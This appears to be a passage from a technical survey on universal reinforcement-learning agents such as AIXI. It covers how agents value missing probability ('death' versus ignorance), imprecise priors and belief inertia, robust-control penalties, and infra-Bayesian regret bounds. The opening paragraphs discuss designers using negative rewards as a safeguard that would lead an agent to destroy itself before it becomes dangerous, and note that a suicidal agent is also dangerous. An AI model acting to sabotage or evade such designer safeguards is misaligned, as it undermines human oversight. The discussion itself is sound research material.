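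Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain death if rewards can't be negative and some other action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, because the agent would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself until it was a danger to people. They concede that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult.

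The safeguard also requires the agent to expect no further observations after its destruction. AIXI's mixture includes programs in which a crushed robot keeps receiving blank observations and a reward of −1 forever. An agent that gives most of the weight to such programs has no reason to seek destruction. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

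### What a surviving agent believes

Surviving makes an agent more confident that it is safe, even if it isn't. Every environment in which the agent can die has a safe twin in which it can't, and in which all other observations keep the same relative probabilities. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds the agent assigns to the risky environment over its safe twin never rise, and that they fall whenever the agent survives a round in which it could have died.

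Suppose an environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 in every round, and the agent initially considers this environment and an otherwise identical safe one equally likely. After the agent survives 50 rounds, its odds on the risky environment have fallen to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005 to 1. It now puts its chance of dying in the next round at about 0.05 percent. If the environment is in fact risky, the chance is still 10 percent, and only the agent's death could have provided the evidence to correct its belief. The agent has not reasoned badly, since only about one agent in 200 would survive that long in the risky environment.

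They also prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero along the actions it actually takes, whether or not the environment is safe. We learn little from this limit about an environment with a constant risk of death, because no agent survives there forever. The falling odds are more informative because they apply to every survivor after any number of rounds.

The agent never tests its beliefs about actions it avoids. In another example, one action is always safe and the other takes the agent over a cliff to its death. AIXI never jumps, so the relative odds of this environment and an otherwise identical one where jumping is harmless never change. AIXI becomes sure that it will survive if it keeps choosing the safe action, but it may go on believing that it would die if it jumped.

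With rewards between 0 and 1, the cliff therefore works as a conditional threat, much like the hells in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.6 a round, while jumping either kills the agent, with probability $w$, or gives 0.9 a round. Jumping has an expected value of $0.9(1-w)$ a round, so the agent stays if $w$ is above one third. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the value of staying becomes −0.4 and the value of jumping becomes $-0.1(1-w)$. The agent now jumps whatever the value of $w$, and the advantage of jumping grows as the agent becomes more certain that the fall is fatal.

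### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose another interpretation, in which a program that stops printing may be a predictor that has nothing more to predict, even though the world continues. In the example with three programs, the mixture then assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to a 1 and at least 0.3 to a 0, and leaves the other 0.2 unassigned, so the probability of a 1 could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. The semimeasure therefore describes a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

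To value a policy, they use the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a utility function $u$ and a semimeasure $\nu$ whose total is 1, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db \;+\; \int_{-\infty}^0 \big[\nu(u \ge b) - 1\big]\,db .$$

Here $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to histories with a utility of at least $b$. Probability that goes missing after some history counts toward this guarantee only if every continuation of that history has a utility of at least $b$. The integral is the expected utility when the distribution is an ordinary one. For these semimeasures, a theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler shows that it equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set. An agent that maximizes it therefore follows the maxmin rule, with Murphy choosing what happens after a program stops printing.

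In the earlier button B example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the utility is 0.4 if observations continue. For the missing half of the probability, Murphy chooses a reward of 0 forever. So $\nu(u \ge b)$ is 0.5 for $b$ between 0 and 0.4, and 0 above that. The integral is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, the same value as under the death interpretation.

After the shift, Murphy can choose a reward of −1 forever, and only the second integral matters. For $b$ between −1 and −0.6, the guarantee is 0.5 and the bracket is −0.5, which contributes −0.2. For $b$ between −0.6 and 0, nothing is guaranteed and the bracket is −1, which contributes −0.6. The total is −0.8, compared with −0.4 for button A. A is better by 0.4 on both scales, so the agent presses A each time. Subtracting a constant from every reward now lowers every policy's worst case by the same amount.

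Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same values whenever rewards are nonnegative and can be zero. AIXI in its usual form meets both conditions, so it already acts like a pessimist about the probability its mixture leaves unassigned, although it is Bayesian about everything else.

Under the pessimistic interpretation, the agent's behavior depends on the worst reward its designer lists as possible. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. A safe action gives a reward of 1 each round, and a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the observations each time. The first round has a weight of 1/2, and the weight halves each round. Under the death interpretation, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy's Choquet value is higher than 2/3, because zero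 is not a possible reward. It comes to 4/3, so the pessimist takes the risk. The worst outcome it considers possible after the observations end is a reward of 1 every round, which is the same as the safe action gives.

A longer list of possible rewards can have the opposite effect. Suppose button C has a 1 percent chance of ending the observations and otherwise pays 1 every round. If the lowest possible reward is 0, C is worth 0.99 and the agent prefers it to button A. If the designer adds a reward of −100 to the list, C is worth $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$, and the agent goes back to A. The agent may never receive a reward of −100, but it can't learn from its observations that such a reward would not have followed. The missing probability would cancel, as unconditional doom does, only if every option had the same amount of it at the same time.

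### Which values a program can approximate

Taking the worst case also makes some values easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the utility function is nonnegative and continuous, and a program can approximate both it and the semimeasure from below, then a program can also approximate the Choquet value and the value of the best policy from below. The program can begin by assuming the worst outcome for all unassigned probability. As it runs the hypotheses longer, some print further observations, which can raise the estimate but never lower it.

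This generally fails under the death interpretation if some rewards are negative. A program counts as a death worth 0 until it prints an observation, so the estimate may fall if that observation comes with a reward of −1. The practical gain from the pessimistic interpretation is modest, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. Estimates that eventually converge are enough to approximate AIXI's behavior, even if they rise and fall on the way, and Leike and Hutter had already obtained such estimates for the usual rewards.

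Leike discusses Hutter's original definition of a policy's value, which is harder to compute than either of these and counts rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original definition assigns the first action a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second.

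### Choosing what the end is worth

The pessimistic interpretation amounts to one particular choice about the value of death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value equals an ordinary expected utility in which every history that ends has the utility of its worst possible continuation. Under the death interpretation, a designer can choose other values. For example, a rescue robot could receive full utility if its observations end just after it carries someone out of a fire, even though the worst continuation is that the person dies on the way to the hospital. No Choquet integral of this kind can represent that preference, because it never assigns an ending more utility than its worst continuation.

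A designer can also avoid valuing the end at all. Solomonoff normalization ignores the programs that have stopped and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. In the example with three programs, a 1 then has a probability of 0.625 and a 0 has a probability of 0.375. The three approaches value the two buttons as follows:

| Treatment of the missing probability | A, rewards 0 to 1 | B, rewards 0 to 1 | A, rewards −1 to 0 | B, rewards −1 to 0 |
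|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Normalization | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Normalization also makes the choice independent of the shift, but the agent then ignores how much probability is missing. At the cliff, it would value jumping at 0.9 and jump, even if it had started out 99 percent sure that the fall would be fatal.

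The agent can't learn from experience which row of the table is right. All three treatments start from the same programs and weights, and differ only in the assumption they apply when a program outputs no next observation. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled the choice. They point out that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst about it, and suggest looking for a normalization with a better philosophical justification.

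## Sets of priors that evidence cannot narrow

In the cases so far, the agent couldn't learn because its hypotheses made the same predictions about everything it observed. A pessimistic agent that starts from too large a set of priors can also fail to learn, even when its observations clearly favor one hypothesis over another. However much evidence it collects, some priors in the set put so much weight on the wrong hypothesis that the evidence barely changes them, and these priors determine the worst case.

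Sets of priors appeal to people who find a single prior arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of the probability that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who suggests 0.75 would find it hard to explain why it should not be 0.75001. An agent with a set of priors can keep both. It usually updates every prior by Bayes' rule. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any of the updated priors gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. A pessimist uses the lower probability to value a bet on the event.

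### Two hypotheses and ten observations

Suppose a coin lands heads two thirds of the time under hypothesis H and one third of the time under hypothesis K. Each head doubles the odds of H against K. If a prior gives H the probability $p$, then after ten heads in a row it gives H the probability

$$\frac{2^{10}\,p}{2^{10}\,p + (1-p)} .$$

If the agent's priors for H run from 0.01 to 0.99, the lowest rises to about 0.91 and the highest to about 0.99999, so the width of the range shrinks from 0.98 to about 0.09.

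Now suppose the agent's set contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1. After the evidence, a prior that gave H one chance in 1,025 makes H and K equally likely, and one that gave H one chance in a million has risen only to about 0.001. In general, for any posterior probability $x$ strictly between 0 and 1, the set contains a prior that leads to it, with odds of $x/(1-x)$ divided by 1,024. The posteriors therefore still cover everything between 0 and 1, and they would even after ten thousand heads.

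| Priors for H | After ten observations that each favor H by 2 to 1 | After ten observations equally likely under H and K |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.99999 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| All between 0 and 1 | All between 0 and 1 | All between 0 and 1 |

An agent that can choose between a certain payoff of 0.5 and a bet that pays 1 if H is true will bet after seven heads if it has the narrower set. With the wider set it never bets, just as if H and K were untestable.

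If H is true, any prior in the wider set that gives it a positive probability eventually becomes almost certain of it. But no number of tosses is enough to make all the priors almost certain at once. A union of H and K has the same problem if the agent updates in this way, because the lowest weighted average of two values is the lower value.

### Near-ignorance and errors of observation

The statistician Peter Walley argued in a 1991 book on imprecise probability that someone who knows nothing about an event should satisfy two principles. The symmetry principle is that they should not favor any possible outcome over another. The embedding principle is that the probability they give to drawing a black marble should not depend on whether they list the other colors separately or together as "not black". A uniform prior violates the embedding principle, since it gives black a probability of 1/2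 when the other colors are grouped and 1/11 when ten of them are listed separately. Walley proved that only vacuous beliefs satisfy both principles. Vacuous beliefs assign a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 to every event that is neither certain nor impossible. He also proved that they stay vacuous no matter what data is observed.

His way out was near-ignorance, which is vacuous about some questions and not about others. For a coin, his best-known model uses beta distributions as priors over the unknown chance of heads. A beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$ acts like a record of $a$ imaginary heads and $b$ imaginary tails. Walley's set contains all those in which $a$ and $b$ are positive and add up to a fixed number $s$. Before any tosses, the probability of heads is $a/s$, which can be anything between 0 and 1. After $m$ heads in $n$ tosses, it lies between

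$$\frac{m}{n+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m+s}{n+s} .$$

With $s = 2$ and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range is 0.499 to 0.501. The agent had no opinion about the first toss, but the range is now narrow because no prior in its set counted for more than two tosses' worth of evidence. That limit is itself an opinion, since it makes the agent give a probability of at most 1/3 to the first two tosses being different, although the probability for a fair coin is 1/2.

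*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that even a small chance of observation error can prevent an agent with near-ignorance priors from learning. Suppose a medical test is wrong 1 percent of the time for both healthy and ill people, and 300 of 1,000 people test positive. If nobody in the population were ill, all 300 positives would have to be false, which is extremely unlikely but has a positive probability. Walley's set contains priors so concentrated near "nobody is ill" that this remains the most probable explanation, and others so concentrated near "everybody is ill" that the 700 negative results are probably errors. The probability that the next person is ill therefore still ranges from 0 to 1. If the test were perfect, a single positive result would rule out "nobody is ill", and the agent would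 learn as quickly as in the coin example.

Any positive error rate blocks learning, and one in a billion does so as completely as 1 percent. The general theorem covers every near-ignorance set and any quantity that depends continuously on the unknown chances. Suppose the set allows the quantity's expected value to be as high as possible. If the likelihood of the data is continuous and positive wherever the quantity reaches its maximum, the set still allows that highest expected value after the data come in. The same holds for the minimum. Measurements with normally distributed noise always meet the likelihood condition, because a normal distribution gives every reading a positive density.

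Piatti and colleagues work out exactly when an agent using Walley's own set can learn. The lower probability of illness rises above 0 only after a result that healthy people never produce, and the upper probability falls below 1 only after a result that ill people never produce. Suppose a test never gives a false positive but misses some cases. The agent can then learn from a positive result that the illness exists, but it can't learn that the illness is rare, however many negative results it sees. A pessimist who fears the illness therefore still has to plan for almost everyone having it.

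A Bayesian with an ordinary prior could ignore an error rate of one in a billion and get nearly the same answers. An agent with a near-ignorance set of priors learns normally if it ignores that error rate, but learns nothing if it accounts for it. Piatti and colleagues consider this strong evidence against using near-ignorance in real problems. They recommend looking for weak beliefs that are stronger than near-ignorance, even if that means giving up the symmetry or embedding principle.

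### Vallinder's argument that inertia is everywhere

Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia. James Joyce holds that an agent's probabilities should not go beyond its evidence, so its set should contain every probability function compatible with what it knows. He accepts belief inertia as a consequence. For a coin of unknown bias, the probability of heads can be anything between 0 and 1, even after 500 heads and 500 tails. Joyce defends this by saying that someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no definite view about how the tosses should change their opinion.

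He also mentions, without endorsing it, a repair that excludes two kinds of priors: those that give no probability to some interval of possible biases, and those whose initial probability of heads is too extreme, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9. Vallinder (2018), in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that this does not help, because for any value between 0.1 and 0.9 and any sequence of tosses, the set still contains a prior that gives heads exactly that probability after the tosses. For example, the beta prior that acts like 3,500 imaginary heads and 500 imaginary tails gives heads an initial probability of 0.875, so the repair allows it. After 500 real heads and 500 real tails, it still gives heads a probability of 0.8.

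Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if each parameter of the beta prior is at most $m$ times the other. But this restricts only the initial probability of heads, so his theorem still applies. With $m = 9$, for example, the prior with 3,500 heads and 500 tails is still allowed. The agent needs a limit on the sum of the two parameters, like Walley's $s$. If no prior counts for more than ten imaginary tosses, then after observing 500 heads and 500 tails, the agent's probabilities of heads all lie between 0.495 and 0.505.

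Vallinder argues that on Joyce's view, the problem with coins of completely unknown bias extends to almost everything an agent might believe, so it would not help Joyce to say that such coins are rare. His argument starts with the agent's set before it has any evidence, which should contain every probability function compatible with having no evidence. Some rules do constrain these functions. For example, if the agent learns that an event has an objective chance of 0.3, it should give the event a probability of 0.3. But such rules only constrain what the agent should believe once it has learned something else, and leave every unconditional probability open. Before any evidence, the agent's probability for every contingent proposition therefore ranges from 0 to 1.

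The agent could narrow this range by learning the objective chance of an event, but it has no way to learn it. Counting past cases fails, as it does for the coin. The agent might instead infer the chance of heads from the coin's symmetry, but then it has to know that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference. It would learn this from physics, but its probability for any physical theory also ranges from 0 to 1. Relying on an expert has the same problem, because the agent first has to establish who is an expert. Vallinder concludes that the agent's probability for any proposition stays between 0 and 1 unless its evidence logically entails that the proposition is true or false.

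With the set of priors Vallinder describes, even medical statistics can't put an upper limit on the risk of a stroke, so a pessimistic agent would have to plan as though a stroke in the next minute might be certain.

### Which replies amount to choosing a smaller set

If an agent updates every prior in its set by Bayes' rule, the starting set and the evidence determine its range of posterior probabilities. If it also takes the worst case over all of these posteriors, it can escape inertia only by starting with fewer priors.

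One of Vallinder's own suggestions does this. The agent's set would still contain only functions compatible with its evidence, but not necessarily all of them. How many to include would be partly a matter of taste, with some agents more cautious than others. He admits that this gives up much of the advantage over ordinary Bayesians, since the reason for using a set was to avoid arbitrary choices.

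Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that rationality requires the ability to learn from relevant evidence, and that a large class of sets has no problem with inertia. Such a requirement favors smaller sets, but for a reason the agent has before it sees any evidence. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes solving the problem with constraints that apply to a set as a whole. This approach suits the problem well, because each beta prior in the coin example learns from evidence even though the set does not. But if the agent still updates each prior by Bayes' rule, a constraint that removes the inertia must also rule out some of the sets that the evidence allowed, including the largest one.

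*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma for people who share Joyce's motivation. If an agent keeps every prior that its evidence allows, new evidence cannot narrow its beliefs, but if it drops some, its beliefs no longer seem to reflect only its evidence. Joyce accepts the inertia for the coin. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that accepting it could also make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it thought of a hypothesis before or after collecting the evidence, which Xu finds difficult to accept.

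Another suggestion is to keep all the priors but give them weights that change with the evidence. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the agent could be more confident that the chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6, even though its full range hasn't changed. This describes learning better, but a pessimist still has to decide which priors count when it takes the worst case. The weights affect its choices only if it ignores priors with low weights, and then it is acting on a smaller set.

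An agent can also learn without dropping any prior if it chooses a complete plan before the evidence arrives. Wald compared statistical procedures this way, and the infra-Bayesian update preserves this approach. Suppose the agent sees 11 tosses of the coin that favors heads under H and tails under K, then has to name the true hypothesis and earns 1 if it is right. If it plans to name H after a majority of heads and K otherwise, it is right with a probability of about 0.88 under either hypothesis, so its worst-case expected payoff over all priors is also about 0.88. An agent that waits for the tosses, updates every prior and then takes the worst case can guarantee an expected payoff of no more than 0.5, which it gets by guessing at random.

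Both agents have the same set of priors and see the same tosses. The planner does better because it weights each mistake by its probability. If K is true, a majority of heads is unlikely, so a plan to name H after seeing one loses little. But planning doesn't help with untestable hypotheses. If the tosses have the same probabilities under H and K, any plan that is right more than half the time under H is right less than half the time under K. The inertia in the coin example therefore comes from both the way the agent updates and the size of its set, but the inertia of a conditional threat remains under either way of updating.

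### Discarding models that fit the data badly

An agent can also start with a large set of priors and drop some as data come in. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) proposes such a rule. It defines a theory as a prior combined with an account of how each past observation came about. After every observation, the agent calculates how probable the whole record is under each theory. It keeps the theories under which the record is at least $\alpha$ times as probable as under the best theory, where $0 < \alpha \le 1$, and updates their priors by Bayes' rule.

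In the coin example, let the set contain every prior from 0 to 1 inclusive, and let $\alpha = 0.1$. After three heads, the best prior fits the record only eight times as well as the worst, so the agent keeps them all and the probability of H still ranges from 0 to 1. After four heads, the agent discards every prior below 0.04, and the probability of H ranges from 0.4 to 1. After ten heads, it ranges from about 0.99 to 1. The rule therefore removes the inertia without requiring the designer to exclude any prior in advance.

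Vallinder considers a simpler rule that discards a prior if it gave the latest evidence a probability below some fixed threshold. He objects that the result can depend on the order of the evidence and that the agent may end up with no priors. Epstein and Schneider's rule avoids both problems. Each time, it compares theories on all the evidence so far, so a theory dropped earlier can return, and the theory that best fits the evidence is always kept.

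Their rule also applies when an agent can't learn everything. They describe urns that each hold five balls. A coin toss determines whether one ball, shared by every urn, is black or white. A different person chooses the other four balls for each urn, including at least one black and one white. Suppose 60 percent of the draws are black. The shared ball may be black, with an average of two black balls among the other four. It could also be white, if every urn happened to contain three other black balls. Without trimming, the agent would take both explanations equally seriously forever. Trimming eventually eliminates the second, so the agent becomes confident that the shared ball is black. It remains cautious about the other four balls in the next urn, because past urns provide no evidence about them.

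Epstein and Schneider prove that the agent's beliefs about the fixed features converge to a single value if the observed frequencies settle down and one value explains them better than any other. The theorem also requires that some prior in the set give that value a positive probability, and that the priors that do so not give it arbitrarily small probabilities. It does not cover the features that the agent treats as changing, and the modeler decides in advance which features those are. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* uses a different plausibility test, based on expected log-likelihood, under which some of the uncertainty may remain even with a single fixed urn.

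None of this removes a conditional threat, such as the one against playing the right machine in the earlier example. As long as the agent plays only the left machine, a theory that includes the threat passes the test whenever the same theory without the threat does. This holds even if $\alpha = 1$, when only the best-fitting theories survive. The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because two values fit the record equally well. The rule does remove threats attached to environments that the data refute, such as one in which the left machine pays 0.3 a round instead of 0.1.

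The way Epstein and Schneider keep the agent's plans consistent also puts it at a disadvantage. The agent works backward from the end and takes the worst case separately at each step. In the earlier example with the red and green lights, such an agent assumes that neither green nor going left after red will give any reward, although no single environment fits both assumptions. It plans to go right, with a guarantee of 0.2, and does so. The infra-Bayesian agent went left, with a guarantee of 0.5. Because the agent doesn't use the likelihood of each environment over the whole plan, it needs trimming to achieve what the planner in the coin example achieved without trimming.

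### Models that are hard to tell from a baseline

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a baseline model and let the agent worry about other models that are hard to distinguish from it. They measure this difficulty by imagining a statistician who sees a record of a given length and has to say which of two models produced it. The detection-error probability is the statistician's average chance of being wrong when both models are equally likely beforehand. A designer picks a limit, such as 0.1, and admits only models with a detection-error probability at least that high.

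With the coin, the error probability is about 0.12 after 11 tosses and 0.09 after 15. If H is the baseline and the limit is 0.1, the agent excludes K after 15 tosses. The statistician can only guess between a threat and its harmless twin as long as the agent follows its policy, so the error probability is 1/2. That is the highest it can be, and no limit a designer could choose excludes the threat. This is reasonable to a statistician, since the rule is meant to protect the agent against exactly those models its data can't exclude. But if a pessimist uses a plain worst case, every disaster the data provide no evidence about stays in the set.

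### An entropy penalty

Hansen and Sargent also use a softer rule, which allows Murphy to choose any model but charges him for moving away from the baseline. If $P$ is the baseline, the agent values a policy at

$$\min_{Q}\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[U] + \theta\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\Big) = -\theta\,\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-U/\theta}\big].$$

Here $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities under $Q$ and under $P$. It is zero if the two models agree and infinite if $Q$ allows something that $P$ rules out. Murphy's penalty for each unit of relative entropy is $\theta$. If $\theta$ is very large, he stays at the baseline and the agent is Bayesian. If $\theta$ is close to zero, the agent follows the maxmin rule over everything that is possible under the baseline.

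Suppose that leaving a policy leads to ruin, worth 0, with probability $q$ under the baseline, and is otherwise worth 1. With $\theta = 0.2$, the agent values leaving as follows:

| Baseline probability of ruin $q$ | Bayesian value | Value with the penalty | Probability of ruin that Murphy chooses | Plain maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0 |
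| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0 |

Under plain maxmin, leaving is worth 0 if the set includes the threat and 1 if the designer omits it. With the penalty, the value falls gradually from 1 as $q$ rises from 0. A designer who can't decide whether to include a far-fetched threat can give it a probability of one in a million, and the agent will behave almost as if the threat were absent. This works even though no data can distinguish the threat from its twin, because the penalty depends on the two models' differing predictions for an agent that leaves the policy, while the detection test uses only the record of an agent that stayed.

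The agent's behavior still depends on the prior. If staying is worth a guaranteed 0.5, the agent leaves when $q$ is 0.05, because leaving is then worth about 0.58, but stays when $q$ is 0.1. It switches at about 0.076, whereas a Bayesian switches at 0.5. An agent that stays never observes what would happen if it left, so a designer who sets $q$ to 0.1 instead of 0.05 makes it stay permanently.

The designer also has to choose $\theta$, which matters just as much. The agent in this example stays if $q$ is above about 0.38 when $\theta = 1$, but above about 0.000045 when $\theta = 0.05$. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing $\theta$ so that the model Murphy picks would be hard to detect in the available data. But an agent that has never left its policy has no data about leaving, so it cannot detect any model Murphy picks, and the test allows every value of $\theta$.

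The penalty also offers much less protection if utilities can be very low. Suppose ruin is worth −10 instead of 0, with $\theta = 0.2$ and a baseline probability of ruin of 0.001. A Bayesian values leaving at 0.989. The agent with the penalty values it at about −8.6, because when Murphy makes ruin likely, expected utility falls by far more than the relative entropy penalty rises.

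## Infra-Bayesian learning with and without traps

The weights in an agent's prior stop mattering once it lives long enough, provided it can undo every mistake, but they can matter forever if some mistakes are permanent. Infra-Bayesian learning theory makes the first claim precise. Its theorems do not cover permanent mistakes.

### Regret against a law

Let $\gamma$ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The agent's utility is

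$$U_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

which lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. An agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ plans over a lifespan of roughly $1/(1-\gamma) = 1{,}000$ rounds. If $V_\Lambda(\pi)$ is the lowest expected utility that the law $\Lambda$ allows for policy $\pi$, the regret of $\pi$ against that law is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda) = \max_{\sigma} V_\Lambda(\sigma) - V_\Lambda(\pi).$$

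A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, whose regret against every law in the class tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Regret compares the agent's reward with what the law guarantees, which may be less than the agent could earn in the actual environment. If a machine really pays 0.8 a round and a law guarantees only 0.7, an agent that averages 0.7 has low regret against that law. But several laws can be true at once. If the class also contains a law that guarantees 0.8, the agent has to earn nearly 0.8 to have low regret against both. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against every law therefore benefits when the environment is favorable. Its average reward is close to or above the highest guarantee among the true laws.

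### Why the weights stop mattering

Take a learnable class of laws $\Lambda_1, \Lambda_2, \dots$ and any prior that gives each of them a positive weight $w_i$. For each $\gamma$, let the agent follow the policy with the highest weighted value $V(\pi)$. These policies learn the class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, also by Matolcsi, gives a short proof.

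The best value attainable under each law doesn't depend on what the agent does. A policy that maximizes the weighted value therefore also minimizes the weighted average regret,

$$R_\gamma(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda_i).$$

Since the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret tending to zero against every law. Its average regret tends to zero too. Finitely many laws hold nearly all the weight, and the others can add no more than the small weight they have left. The optimal policy has an average regret at least as low. No regret is negative, so no single term can exceed the whole sum, and

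$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda_i) \le \frac{R_\gamma(\pi)}{w_i}.$$

A small weight $w_i$ delays learning but doesn't prevent it, because the weight is fixed while the average regret shrinks to zero. If a law has a weight of one in 1,000, an average regret of 0.0001 allows a regret of up to 0.1 under that law, but an average regret of 0.000001 allows at most 0.001.

The earlier example of an unfamiliar machine shows the delay. The familiar machine pays 0.5 a round, and the unfamiliar one pays either 0.9 or 0.3. Over $T$ rounds without discounting, trying the unfamiliar machine gains $0.4T$ if it is good and loses 0.2 if it is bad. If the agent assigns a probability of one in a million to the machine being good, it tries the machine only if $T$ is more than about 500,000.

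If a single pull of the bad machine instead ends all reward, a trial still gains $0.4T$ in the good case but loses $0.5T$ in the bad one. The lifespan $T$ cancels out, so the agent tries the machine only if it assigns the good case a probability above 5/9.

The theorem applies only to agents that combine their laws in a weighted mixture, and only to laws with positive weight in that mixture. An agent that holds the good and bad cases as a union never tries the machine, however long it lives, even if a bad pull loses only 0.2. Positive weights are also not enough if the class isn't learnable. This is why Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can give every environment some weight and still keep the agent on one policy.

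### Laws that an agent can learn

The simplest learnable laws are bandit laws. A bandit law gives each action a credal set over outcomes that doesn't depend on earlier rounds. Murphy can choose a different distribution from the set each round and plan far ahead to mislead the agent. Matolcsi shows that a simple rule still works. The agent plays the action with the best average reward so far, and it tries the others less and less often but never stops.

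Suppose one machine may pay anything between 0.3 and 0.7 on average, and another always pays 0.4. Murphy could let the first machine pay 0.7 for 1,000 pulls to attract the agent, then reduce it to 0.3. After another 3,000 pulls, the machine's average falls to 0.4 and the agent switches. By then the low payouts have only cancelled the earlier surplus, so the agent has earned as much as it would have on the second machine.

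Kosoy proved that a much broader class is learnable. In this class, the world has finitely many states, which the agent may be unable to see, and each action leads to a credal set of possible next states. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever Murphy does within the law. A robot that can always return to its charging station may satisfy this condition, but not if the law allows Murphy to lock a door behind the robot permanently.

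A small change in wording can therefore turn a learnable law into a conditional threat. The earlier law about the left and right machines was such a threat because it guaranteed the left machine's payments only until the agent played the right one. If the law instead guarantees 0.1 whenever the agent plays the left machine, it is a bandit law, and trying the right machine risks only one round's reward. The weight on the more favorable law, on which the right machine pays 0.9, then no longer has to exceed 1/9. Any positive weight is enough for the agent to try the right machine if it lives long enough.

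### How fast an agent can learn

For a designer who also wants to know how long learning takes, Appel and Kosoy derive bounds on total regret over $T$ rounds. In their setting, a model assigns each action a credal set, and the environment may respond to the full history. They use a stricter definition of learnability, which requires total regret to grow no faster than $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1.

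Their main tool is the decision-estimation coefficient, which they adapt from work on ordinary probabilistic models. It measures the regret that the agent cannot avoid while it is still uncertain. At each step, the agent has an estimate of how the environment behaves. Under the actions it is considering, some models would look almost the same as this estimate, so those actions would not help to rule them out. The agent chooses its action, possibly at random, to keep its regret low under all of these models. The coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the regret that remains after the best such choice, where $\varepsilon$ sets how similar a model must be to count.

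A set-valued model counts as similar to the estimated distribution if its set nearly contains that distribution. A vague model is therefore similar to almost any estimate. But it guarantees little reward, so the agent rarely has much regret against it.

If $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of models, total regret is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

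Here $\beta$ limits the total error of the agent's estimates, $\alpha$ limits how much they overstate the reward, and $\delta$ is the chance that either limit fails. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can learn the class in the stricter sense.

Appel and Kosoy produce the estimates with an imaginary betting market. Each model has a bettor who makes money if the model is true and the market's predictions contradict it. Since the total wealth is fixed, the predictions can't keep contradicting a true model. With only these bettors, the agent could still be too optimistic. For example, if a law guarantees at least 0.7, the machine pays 0.8 and the market predicts 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the law but too high. A pessimistic bettor profits from such overestimates and so limits them.

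With a finite number of models, $\beta$ is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 12 with 1,000 models and 19 with a million, so adding many hypotheses to the prior makes estimation only slightly harder. Adding them can still raise the coefficient if testing the actions that are best under the new models loses a lot of reward.

One of their results concerns an agent that repeats episodes of $H$ steps, in a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Over $T$ episodes, they prove that its regret can be as low as

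$$\tilde{O}\big(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\big),$$

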